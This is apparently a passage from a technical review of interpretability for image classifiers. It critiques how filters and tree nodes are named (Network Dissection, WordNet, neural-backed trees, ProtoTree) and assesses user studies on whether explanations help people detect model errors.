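Zhang and colleagues assign each filter to a body part before drawing a pie chart for a bird. They estimate which region of each photograph activates the filter. For the CUB-200-2011 birds, they compare these regions with the positions of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail) and name the filter after the nearest one.

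This rule gives every filter a name. Suppose a filter responds to the feet, which are on average 40 pixels from the tail and 55 from the breast. It becomes a "tail" filter, and so might a filter that responds to the branch the bird is sitting on. The pie chart then counts both under the tail. Zhang and colleagues use feet and wings as examples of what a filter can represent, but neither is among the four landmarks.

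Their test of part contributions can't detect such an error, because it erases the filters named "breast" rather than the breast in the photograph. If someone swapped the names "breast" and "tail" throughout, the errors for the two parts would trade places and the average error would stay the same. They concede that, without part labels in training, their loss makes each filter represent a part only roughly, and that a filter may activate wrongly on a few difficult images.

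### The concept that overlaps most

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, offer a much longer list of names. They use the 1,197 concepts of BRODEN and treat each filter as if it were trying to outline each concept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every BRODEN image through the network and record the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, over all positions and images.
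3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels and mark the pixels at or above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for filter $k$ on image $x$.
4. Compare the masks with the regions $L_c(x)$ that people labelled as concept $c$.
5. Give the filter the concept with the highest score.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the label share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

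$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose the masks of the invented filter that responds to the sky behind flying birds cover 10,000 pixels in total, of which 6,000 are sky and 1,500 are wing. The image collection contains 100,000 sky pixels and 8,000 wing pixels. For sky, the IoU is 6,000 / (10,000 + 100,000 − 6,000) = 0.058. For wing, it is 1,500 / (10,000 + 8,000 − 1,500) = 0.091. Because wing has the higher IoU, the procedure names the filter "wing", although its masks contain four times as much sky.

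This happens because the masks cover only a small, fixed share of all positions and can never fill a large concept. Even a mask that lay entirely within the sky would score only 0.1 here. (Bau and colleagues add up the areas only over images that have a label of the same category as the concept, which the example ignores.)

They count a filter as a detector only if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and they keep only the highest-ranked label. In the example, both concepts pass the cutoff, but a reader would see only "wing". *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) writes the last step as an argmax over the concepts. An argmax always returns a concept, so a filter can stay unnamed only if the cutoff is applied. The paper charts the named filters of VGG16 with and without the cutoff.

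The cutoff, an IoU of 0.04, is also low. If the mask and the labelled region are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share about 8% of their area, and an IoU of 0.30 means about 46%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach at most 0.30. Even in ResNet, the network they found most interpretable, only a small fraction of filters passes 0.04. The coarse feature maps and the fixed threshold partly explain these results, so a low IoU does not prove that a name is wrong. The same paper raises the more serious problem that overlap does not show whether the network uses the filter to detect that concept.

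Other evidence supports the method. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 images with the strongest responses for each filter of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the top convolutional layer, people agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 filters. Among those, they accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Most trees are attached near the top of the network, where the labels are better, but the top layer's percentages leave out the 62 filters for which people had not agreed on any description.

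Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name individual filters. They mixed this layer's 256 filters with a random rotation, much as Hada and colleagues later mixed VGG16's activations, and the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. A network's accuracy does not show how easily its filters can be named, since adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of matched concepts.

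### Names taken from the classes

Wan and colleagues name a node after the nearest ancestor its classes share in WordNet. This procedure does not use images, and it always finds a name because all nouns in WordNet share one ancestor.

If the classes under a node have little in common, its name becomes very broad, which is at least a warning. In Wan and colleagues' weaker network, the node above frog, cat and airplane would get a name about as broad as "object". They conclude that an inaccurate network's hierarchy cannot explain the decisions of an accurate one. A broad name can also hide a real similarity, such as fish and boats both being aquatic. Some nodes in the CIFAR-100 tree seem to group classes by a blue background.

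A node's name can also change far more than the node does. A node above cat, dog and horse would be called "placental". If the clustering adds a frog, the name becomes "vertebrate", and if it adds a truck instead, the name becomes something like "object". The node's score is an average over its classes, so three quarters of it comes from cat, dog and horse in either case, but the one added class determines the name.

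In *Concept Flow Models*, a language model names each group from the classes in it. It can suggest "aquatic things", which WordNet cannot, but it could also produce a plausible phrase for an accidental group, such as "things that leap or fly" for frog, cat and airplane. The language model was given neither the photographs nor the weights, so its phrase is a guess about why the classes are together.

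| Procedure | What it compares | Possible names | Result when no name fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest landmark | The filter's active region and marked body parts | Four for birds | The nearest part |
| Network Dissection | The filter's strongest activations and labelled regions | 1,197 concepts | The largest overlap, unless someone applies the cutoff |
| WordNet | The names of the classes below the node | Nouns in the hierarchy | A very broad noun |
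| Language model | The names of the classes below the node | Any phrase | A phrase that sounds plausible |

### Filters that respond to several things

Researchers were already asking how often no name fits before most of these trees existed. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) studied an AlexNet retrained to detect objects. Their percentages are dated, since AlexNet is from 2012, but their experiments are unusually thorough.

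They first turned the filters into detectors for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a horse's torso or a bicycle's wheel. To make the task as easy as they could, they used images from the network's own training set, cropped them to the object, adjusted each filter's active region to fit the part, and searched for the best combination of filters. They counted a part as learned if the detector's average precision was above 30. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many instances a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed, most of them large, like torsos, or distinctive, like wheels.

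In another experiment, two people looked at the ten strongest responses of each of the 256 top-layer filters, separately for each kind of object. If at least seven of the ten showed the same thing, they named it. For an average kind of object, 7% of the filters matched a part, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour. A few cases were unclear, and the remaining 78% matched nothing the two people could identify. The nearest-landmark rule would have assigned a body part to each filter in that 78%.

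One filter responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. This filter is polysemantic, though Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the three parts might share some property that people do not notice. A tree for cars alone, like the single-category trees of Zhang and colleagues, could reasonably label the filter "wheel". In a tree that separates cars from cows and cats, the filter would send all three categories down the same branch, and no single part name would describe the node.

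Filters that a tree selects may be easier to name than most. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues erased each filter in turn and recorded how much the correct class's score fell. On average, only nine of the 256 filters clearly mattered for a class, and 40% of those matched a part of an object. A tree also picks filters that separate classes, so its filters should be meaningful more often than a random sample. But another 30% of the important filters matched things like a piece of a part or several parts together, and 18% matched nothing.

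The two experiments also gave different counts of the parts the network had learned. People recognised 59 of the annotated parts, while the detection test found 34. According to Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the counts differ because people saw only the ten images with the strongest responses, while the detection test covered every instance and penalised false alarms.

The same gap affects the trees, because a node separates images at a threshold that may be far below the filter's strongest responses. Townsend and colleagues named filters from the images that activated them most, but counted a filter as active whenever it was above its average. Nearly half the photographs might pass that test. A name that fits the ten photographs with the strongest responses may not fit those near the threshold, which are the most likely to take the wrong branch.

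### Checking a filter's label

A wrong label is hard to detect if the score used to check it is unsuitable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores and illustrates the problem with a neuron that activates only on pets. The neuron activates on photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

The paper uses "recall" for the share of activating images that contain the concept, and "precision" for the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. Its IoU counts whole images instead of pixels.

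| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out the correct label, "pet", because the overly broad "animal" has the same recall and the overly narrow "dog" and "cat" have the same precision.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for any score of how well a concept matches a neuron. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, and the extra labels test adds random ones until there are twice as many. Both changes make a correct concept match the neuron less well, so the score should drop. A score passes if it drops for more than 90% of the neurons, both on real networks and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

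Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Doubling the labels did not lower recall for any neuron. This is worrying because perhaps the most common evaluation, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to show people a neuron's strongest responses and ask whether a label fits them, which amounts to measuring recall. Network Dissection's IoU passes, but the human study that Bau and colleagues used to validate it is close to a recall test.

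Suppose the filter for wheels, legs and paws activates on 60 of 1,000 photographs, 20 with car wheels, 25 with cow legs and 15 with cat paws, and that 25 of the 1,000 contain a wheel. The label "wheel" then has a recall of 20/60 = 0.33, a precision of 20/25 = 0.80 and an IoU of 20/65 = 0.31. If someone checks only the photographs of cars, the recall is 1. Oikarinen and colleagues class a label that names only one of a filter's several concepts as too specific. The label "wing" on the sky filter is too generic, because many photographs contain wings but do not activate the filter.

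Most of the failures come from rare concepts. In simulations, every score except recall passed the extra labels test when the concept was present in more than 10% of the images, but several failed as it became rarer. Checks on common concepts such as "sky" may therefore overstate how well the same score works for rarer ones such as "red chest".

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a network's final layer, each of which stands for a class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67.

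They present their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and study only which inputs activate a neuron. A label could pass every check without describing what the network does with the activation.

### Four steps for a group of classes

For the nodes in a class hierarchy, the thing to check is a choice between groups, such as animals and vehicles. Wan and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

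1. Guess what the node separates, using WordNet or by looking at the classes below it.
2. Collect images of classes that the network has never seen but that the guess covers. Elephants, for example, test a node for animals.
3. Send these images through the node and record the branch each one takes.
4. Score the guess by the share of images that take the expected branch. If the score is low, try another guess.

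For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the guessed name for the root node was "animal or vehicle". Unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100 took the expected branch 80% to 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the node's behaviour extends beyond its ten training classes, since a node that sent everything to the animal side would have failed on the vehicles.

They also used images from TinyImageNet to test four nodes of a tree built on ResNet18, again trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they checked whether the class predicted by an ordinary ResNet18 belonged to the correct group.

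| What the node is supposed to separate | Classes tested | Ordinary ResNet18 | Tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The result for animals and vehicles is lower than on CIFAR-100, but the network and the photographs both changed, so the cause is unclear. The average is also hard to interpret without knowing how many images are on each side. If 50 of the 71 classes were animals, a node that sent every image to the animal branch would score about 70%. Accuracy failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks for a similar reason.

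Wan and colleagues emphasise that the tree beats the ordinary network by 8 to 16 points. The comparison seems to give the tree an advantage at the lower nodes. A node that separates carnivores from ungulates has only two possible outputs, while the ordinary network can also predict "frog" or "ship", which would count as mistakes. This advantage disappears at the root, because every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle. The tree leads by 8.7 points there.

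The labels on the "placental or vertebrate" node overlap. Every placental mammal is a vertebrate, so a dog fits both. The names probably arose because one branch holds cat, deer, dog and horse, whose shared ancestor is "placental", and the other holds bird and frog, whose shared ancestor is "vertebrate". Each branch gets its own WordNet name, so the second label can't be "vertebrates other than placentals". It is also unclear where the network should send a lizard, which belongs with "vertebrate" but looks like neither a bird nor a frog. The node scored 54.89% on the four-step test, close to a coin toss.

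Images that belong to neither branch can be more revealing. Wan and colleagues sent photographs of seashores through a CIFAR-10 tree, and 88% ended up under "vehicle with blue context", mostly as ships. They conclude that the model relies on water. Of their teddy bear photographs, 90% went to the animal side, most often as dogs, which they describe as generalisation to stuffed animals. But teddy bears are not animals and seashores are not vehicles, so both results suggest that the nodes respond to colour and texture that usually accompany the named group.

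In their other check, they searched ImageNet for the pictures closest to a node's average weights. For the tree's "animal" node, these included sea creatures, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, while the pictures for an ordinary ResNet18 were mostly similar to its training classes. The difference supports their claim that the tree's groups are more general, but this check again relies on the strongest examples.

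### Trying names until one fits

The last step of the test is to try another guess if the score is low. Repeating the test on the same images selects a name that fits those images, possibly by coincidence.

A name unrelated to the node is most likely to score well by chance when there are few unseen classes, because images of one class tend to take the same branch. Suppose a test uses nine classes, as it does for motor vehicles and craft, and all images of a class take the same branch. An unrelated name then has a 50% chance of being right for each class, and so a 9% chance of being right for at least seven of the nine, a score of 78% or more. Someone who tries ten unrelated names has about a 61% chance that at least one scores that well. That chance would be smaller, though still above zero, if the names resembled one another.

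Once a node's name has been chosen, it should be judged only by its score on a new set of classes. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise argue that neuron labels should be evaluated on different data from those used to generate them. Wan and colleagues do not include a second set of classes in their four steps.

Testing on new classes does not catch every wrong name, because a wrong name may fit the new classes just as well. For example, if 85% of vehicle photographs showed a road, sky or water, and 85% of animal photographs showed grass, soil or leaves, a node that responded only to the background would send 85% of the images to the expected branch. That is well within the range Wan and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. New species of animal would not reveal the error, since people photograph them in the same kinds of places.

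Only images for which two names predict different branches can help decide between them. Whales and tractors in CIFAR-100 are examples. If the node separates animals from vehicles, whales should go left and tractors right, but if it separates green backgrounds from blue and grey ones, many whales should go right and many tractors left. Separate scores for these two classes would be more informative than the average over all classes.

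### Tying a node to regions of the image

In *SegNBDT*, Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that neural-backed trees offer "only hypothesized decision rules". They applied such trees to segmentation and looked for the parts of the image that influenced each node's decision. Their trees scored 2.1 to 3.7 points below the original networks on three standard datasets.

A node that separates cars from people could work by looking for a car or by looking for a person. To decide which, they compute a map of the pixels that raise the node's score for one of its branches:

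$$\mathcal{L} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k G_k \circ A^k\right)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, $G_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM, an older method, averages each gradient over the whole map and so loses information about where in the image the evidence lies. The classes are then ranked by the fraction of their pixels that is highlighted. Without dividing by class size, roads would nearly always rank first because they are so large. If the highlighted area covers 3,000 of 300,000 road pixels and 1,000 of 20,000 car pixels, the fractions are 1% and 5%, so the car ranks first.

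The node's rule is then the branch whose classes have the highest total score. This improves on a name from WordNet because it depends on the images. But the method sums the class scores instead of averaging them, which favours branches with many classes, and it always picks a branch, however close the totals are.

To find more specific rules, Wan and colleagues remove one kind of object part from the images and measure how much the node's accuracy falls. The part outlines come from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled details such as doors and headlights. For the node that separates cars from everything else, removing doors reduced accuracy the most, but doors are also large. When this drop was divided by part size, headlights ranked highest, and wheels and windows, which other vehicles also have, ranked lower.

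So whether the node is called "door" or "headlight" depends on whether someone divides by part size. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they blacked out parts of objects and recorded the drop in the class score, which correlated strongly with part size (0.87). A part may matter because it is large, or it may matter a lot relative to its size. Both are legitimate findings, but readers cannot tell which is meant from a single word on the node.

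Removing a part cleanly is also difficult. When Wan and colleagues set all car pixels to zero, the network's accuracy on cars fell from 53.1% to 35.9%, presumably because the black shape still looked like a car. Shuffling the car's pixels, which keeps their colours but destroys their arrangement, lowered accuracy to 32.4%. The network could therefore still identify many cars from their outlines or surroundings, neither of which is on the list of parts.

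Surroundings matter more for some classes. Wan and colleagues measured the smallest square of the image that the network needed to classify a pixel correctly. It was 34 pixels wide on average for vegetation and 124 for roads, which have less distinctive texture. One of their nodes, "long vehicle", focuses on rows of windows when there is no truck, bus or train, and on the train when there is one. "Rows of windows" may be a better name, and testing the node on a street with office buildings but no buses would help to decide.

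### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares several names and allows the answer "none of these". For the filter that responds to sky behind flying birds, the candidates might be "wing", "sky" and "flying bird". People can propose the names from one set of photographs but should compare them on another, using a score that passes Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. The second set should include photographs on both sides of the node's threshold, since the threshold determines which branch an image takes.

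Photographs alone may not separate the candidates, because wings and sky usually appear together. Someone therefore has to change one and keep the other. In this invented example, the node sends an image right if the filter's activation exceeds 2.8:

| Photograph | Original sky | Sand in place of the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Wings visible | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Wings painted out | 4.6 | 0.5 |

Painting out the wings never changes the branch the image takes, and replacing the sky always does, so "sky" is the right name. If the original photograph had been the only version with an activation above 2.8, "flying bird" would have been a better name, because the filter would have needed both wings and sky. Painting over a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image would show whether the editing itself affects the activation.

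The same design works for other kinds of node, such as the prototype with the catbird's leaf. For a node that represents a group of classes, researchers could put a cow on a beach and a truck in a meadow. For a node that uses a concept score, they could remove the wheels from a car but leave the road. To learn whether the network also uses what the filter detects, they would have to switch the filter off, as Hada and colleagues did with their masks.

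Checking the names of a tree's nodes is laborious but feasible. Hada and colleagues' tree for 16 ImageNet classes has 39 nodes, 19 of which contain tests. One comparison at each of those 19 nodes, using 50 photographs in four versions each, would need 3,800 images. The root should be checked first, because every image passes through it.

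## What people can do with a tree explanation

Even a correctly named node is useful only if a reader can do something with it. Following earlier research, Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can check its predictions and notice when it has made a sizable mistake. In three surveys, they compared their tree with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. All three surveys used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

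### Finding the misclassified photograph

In one survey, each participant saw three photographs and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. Some participants saw a saliency map and class probabilities for each photograph. Others saw the tree's path without its last step, for example "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)". Wan and colleagues collected 600 responses for each kind of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct responses out of 600 | Share |
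|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and class probabilities | 87 | 14.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 200 | 33.3% |
| Tree path without the last step | 237 | 39.5% |

People using the tree gave only 37 more correct responses than guessing would produce, a gain of about six percentage points. This gain is small but probably not luck. Wan and colleagues conclude that people recognise mistakes nearly three times better with the tree than with saliency maps. That ratio is correct, but it is large mostly because people did so badly with the saliency maps.

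Wan and colleagues explain that saliency maps usually highlight the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong, which makes the task nearly impossible. But the saliency score is strangely low even so, because people who learn nothing from the maps should get about 200 right, not 87. Something must have led them to choose the wrong photographs, perhaps tidier maps or higher probabilities on the misclassified ones. Replacing each saliency answer with a random choice between the other two photographs would have given about 256 right answers, more than the participants who saw the tree got.

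The survey also put the tree at a disadvantage by hiding the final choice between two classes, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur. If the tree mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, the visible part of the path can be the same as for a correct answer. At that rate, about 222 of the 600 responses concerned an error that nobody could have seen.

If participants guessed on those, they got 74 of them right, which leaves 163 correct responses out of the other 378, or 43%. If the sensible-looking paths kept them from picking those photographs, all 237 correct responses came from the other 378, or 63%. So even when the mistake was visible, people probably missed it between 37% and 57% of the time.

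### Following the tree on blurred photographs

Another survey tested whether people follow a model's predictions when doing so helps them. Wan and colleagues reduced the resolution of CIFAR-10 images by a factor of four, so that people could hardly recognise them. Without help, people classified 163 of 600 correctly (27.2%).

Participants then saw a blurred image with two predictions, one from the ordinary network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. The two predictions always differed. The tree was right on 30% of the images, the network on another 30%, and neither on the remaining 40%.

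With this help, 255 of 600 responses were correct (42.5%). The tree's prediction matched 312 responses, the network's matched 167, and 119 responses matched neither. About 52% of responses agreed with the tree although only 30% of its predictions were correct, which Wan and colleagues interpret as an improvement in trust.

The preference for the tree certainly shows trust, but these numbers don't show that the trust was justified. The two models were right equally often, so the preference must come from how the tree presented its answers or from which wrong answers looked plausible. If every image drew the same number of responses, the tree was right for 180 of the 600 people, so at least 132 of the 312 who followed it accepted a wrong answer.

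If the paths had helped people understand the model, people would have followed the tree more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but Wan and colleagues do not report this split. People scored higher than the 30% they would have got by always following one model, so they chose with some care. However, they may have relied on what they could still see in the image. Someone who can make out four legs will prefer "dog" to "truck" without reading any path. Repeating the test with the two class names but no explanations would have shown how much the paths contributed.

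### Which expert to trust

In the remaining survey, participants chose which of two "experts" to trust, one explained by a saliency map and the other by a tree path. They could also choose neither. Wan and colleagues used only images for which both models predicted the same class. Of the 374 people who chose one of the two, 65.9% preferred the tree. On misclassified images the share rose to 73.5%.

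The two models agreed, so when an image was misclassified, both were wrong and the best answer was "neither". The percentages exclude people who answered "neither", so they do not show whether the path made anyone more suspicious. Wan and colleagues take the result as further evidence that people trust their trees more than saliency maps.

A favourable explanation for the 73.5% is that a wrong prediction may have come with a low percentage at one of the steps, and people may have valued an expert whose uncertainty they could see. Alternatively, a path such as "animal, mammal, cat" may sound more like a reason than a highlighted region does, and this may matter most when the answer looks odd. The survey can't separate the two explanations, but if the second is right, the tree would be persuading people exactly when they should doubt the prediction.

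Wan and colleagues also use the paths to find ambiguous photographs in a dataset, which does not depend on trust. If a photograph contains two objects that could each be the label, the node that separates them should be uncertain while the others are confident. They therefore subtract the lowest entropy on the path from the highest. A node split 50 to 50 has an entropy of 1 bit and one split 96 to 4 has 0.24, a difference of 0.76. Half of the ImageNet photographs they show with the highest differences contained ambiguous content. They found no such ambiguity in half of the photographs picked out by the ordinary network's uncertainty. They judged the photographs themselves, and the selection was small.

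### Two tasks for testing explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

In the agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and rates it on a four-point scale, from confident that it is incorrect to confident that it is correct. Each person rated ten photographs, five of which the model had misclassified. In the distinction task, a participant sees four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picks the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations rather than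 their knowledge of birds.

The study used a much simpler form of ProtoTree because the full tree for the 200 bird species, with 511 nodes and up to ten decisions per photograph, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the distinction task, participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and made those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. The two decisions led to one of four classes.

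The results for the bird photographs were:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points | 33.8% |

People were almost as confident in ProtoTree's wrong predictions as in its correct ones, with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 out of 4. Kim and colleagues describe a general pattern of confirmation bias, in which people who are given an explanation tend to believe the prediction.

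The study does not show that the explanations caused this belief, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, since the species names were hidden. That is reasonable for their design, but people may accept most of what any AI system tells them, with or without explanations. The safer conclusion is that ProtoTree's explanations did not reveal its errors to participants.

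The last column uses only photographs that the models had classified correctly. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, ProtoTree's distinction task contained no others, so it measured whether people judged a prototype to be present when the model did, not whether they noticed mistakes. A score of 33.8% is above the 25% expected from guessing, and is what people would get if they made each of the two decisions correctly 58% of the time rather than 50%.

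### Understanding the tree but not the matches

Kim and colleagues checked whether people did badly because they did not know how to read a decision tree. They asked participants questions about a small tree for classifying fruit, and participants answered 86.5% of them correctly.

In another version of the agreement task, people followed ProtoTree's path and picked the first step they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 53.6% in the original version. (The original version's rates in the table average 51.6%.) Neither result was distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

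The difficulty lies in the nodes. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the photograph, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Nauta and colleagues had noticed this mismatch in individual examples.

Participants seemed to use the explanations as intended. On a four-point scale, they rated similarity to the prototypes at 2.4 on average when they believed the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it. They understood that a path is reliable only if its matches are good, but their judgments of which matches were good differed from the network's.

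People also did not realise how little the explanations had helped. Participants in the agreement task rated their understanding of ProtoTree at 3.7 out of 5 on average, both before and after the task. The rating dropped to 3.4 only after they had seen their scores. Across all methods, people wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations before they would choose it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving.

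Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of *HIVE*, arguing that people interpret the points on a rating scale differently and that the rectangles drawn around the patches often cover more than the region that the model responded to. In their own experiments, participants compared two images at a time and could answer that one, both or neither was good. They also replaced the rectangles with outlines of the most strongly activated region. They trained ProtoTree, five other prototype networks and one concept-discovery method on datasets of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and related animals.

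Participants accepted 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes as relevant, recognisable parts, compared with 65.50% for ProtoPNet. But when they saw a prototype beside the region it had matched in a new photograph, they judged only 34.97% of ProtoTree's pairs to be similar. The best of the seven methods reached 42.98%. Two studies with different designs found the same weakness, though some of the mismatches may come from how the regions were drawn.

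Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to use a model's ten strongest prototypes to work out which class it had predicted. They left out ProtoTree because its tree did not fit this task. For four of the five prototype networks tested, people identified the predicted class 85% to 96% of the time. But people who can follow an explanation to the model's prediction will also follow it to a wrong prediction, so this ability doesn't guarantee that they will notice the model's errors.

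### What the other classes look like

Showing the alternatives can make errors easier to notice. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with whole training photographs as explanations, without a tree or prototypes. Sixty people judged whether a classifier had identified a bird correctly. One group saw five photographs of the predicted species, and the other saw one photograph of each of the classifier's five most probable species.

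| Explanation | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five photographs of the predicted species | 22.28% | 90.99% | 54.55% |
| One photograph from each of five species | 49.31% | 79.78% | 64.58% |

The photographs of the predicted species looked so much like the bird being classified that people rejected fewer than a quarter of the classifier's mistakes. When they could compare several species, they caught more than twice as many mistakes but also rejected more correct predictions. The test used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, whereas the classifier was 88.59% accurate. At that accuracy, the additional correct predictions people rejected would have outnumbered the additional mistakes they caught.

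ProtoTree's path ends at one leaf, so it has the same limitation as the five photographs of one species and does not show the birds on the neighbouring leaves. Adding a photograph from the sibling leaf would be easy. In a neural-backed tree, it would also show the final choice, where over a third of the errors happen.

Later prototype methods have not clearly solved the problem. *EPIC* (2025) explains existing networks with prototypes. In its user study, people were confident when the model was right but struggled to identify wrong predictions. *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes for existing networks, had participants rate how similar the prototypes were to the image and choose which of two explanations fitted it better, a weak substitute for a task with right and wrong answers. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) recommends interpreting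 user studies carefully because many ask users to rate an explanation's usefulness, and it calls for studies in real applications.

### Comparisons with a bare prediction

An explanation should be compared with something much simpler, the predicted class and the model's confidence in it. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs and gets 80 right. It is more than 90% confident on 70 of them, of which 66 are right, and less confident on the other 30, of which 14 are right. Someone who rejects every prediction below 90% catches 16 of the 20 errors without any explanation, but also rejects 14 correct predictions. A neural-backed tree displays a percentage at each step, so participants in the survey with three photographs could have done something similar by picking the path with the lowest percentage.

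No study described here seems to have compared a tree, prototype or concept explanation with a prediction and its confidence alone. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) makes this comparison, but for heatmaps and similar training images. On photographs of dogs, people who saw only the prediction and its confidence accepted 66.67% of the predictions, and people who also saw the three most similar training images accepted 73.40%. These shares combine correct and wrong predictions, so a higher share can mean that people judged the predictions better or that they were more gullible.

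Other studies compared showing people an explanation with showing them only the predicted class. In *CoProNN* (2024), participants identified the species in ten images, two of which the model had misclassified. Those who saw only the model's suggestion followed the wrong ones 29.27% of the time, compared with 23.53% for those who also saw explanations based on concept prototypes. The paper concludes that the explanations enable people to identify wrong predictions. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, because the percentages fit groups of about 41 and 34 people, which would mean they followed 24 of 82 and 16 of 68 wrong suggestions.

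Concept bottlenecks also let users correct the explanation. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 12 people with dermatology expertise, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 104 others, who played blackjack with advice from a network that recognised the cards. Some of the blackjack players received advice without explanations.

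The concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Agreeing with the model only helps when it is right, and Furby and colleagues report that people's trust was sometimes misplaced. Of the 12 experts, 5 never changed a concept, and neither did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who could. The players were split into eight groups of about 13, which is too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

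In the largest of these experiments, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 705 participants in two studies. One group received no help, and a second saw only the predicted class. A third also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, and a fourth could change those concepts. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

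In the email study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Their accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the predicted class and 83% with the concepts, but the difference between the last two was not significant. On emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that an explanation helps people resist a wrong prediction, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047) and the study used text rather than images.

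The other study used photographs of two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that showing people the concepts can make them more accurate than showing them the class alone. This happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. Wrongly detected concepts may also reduce trust in the model. The classifier combined the concepts in a weighted sum, so the studies don't show whether a tree of the same concepts would help more or less.

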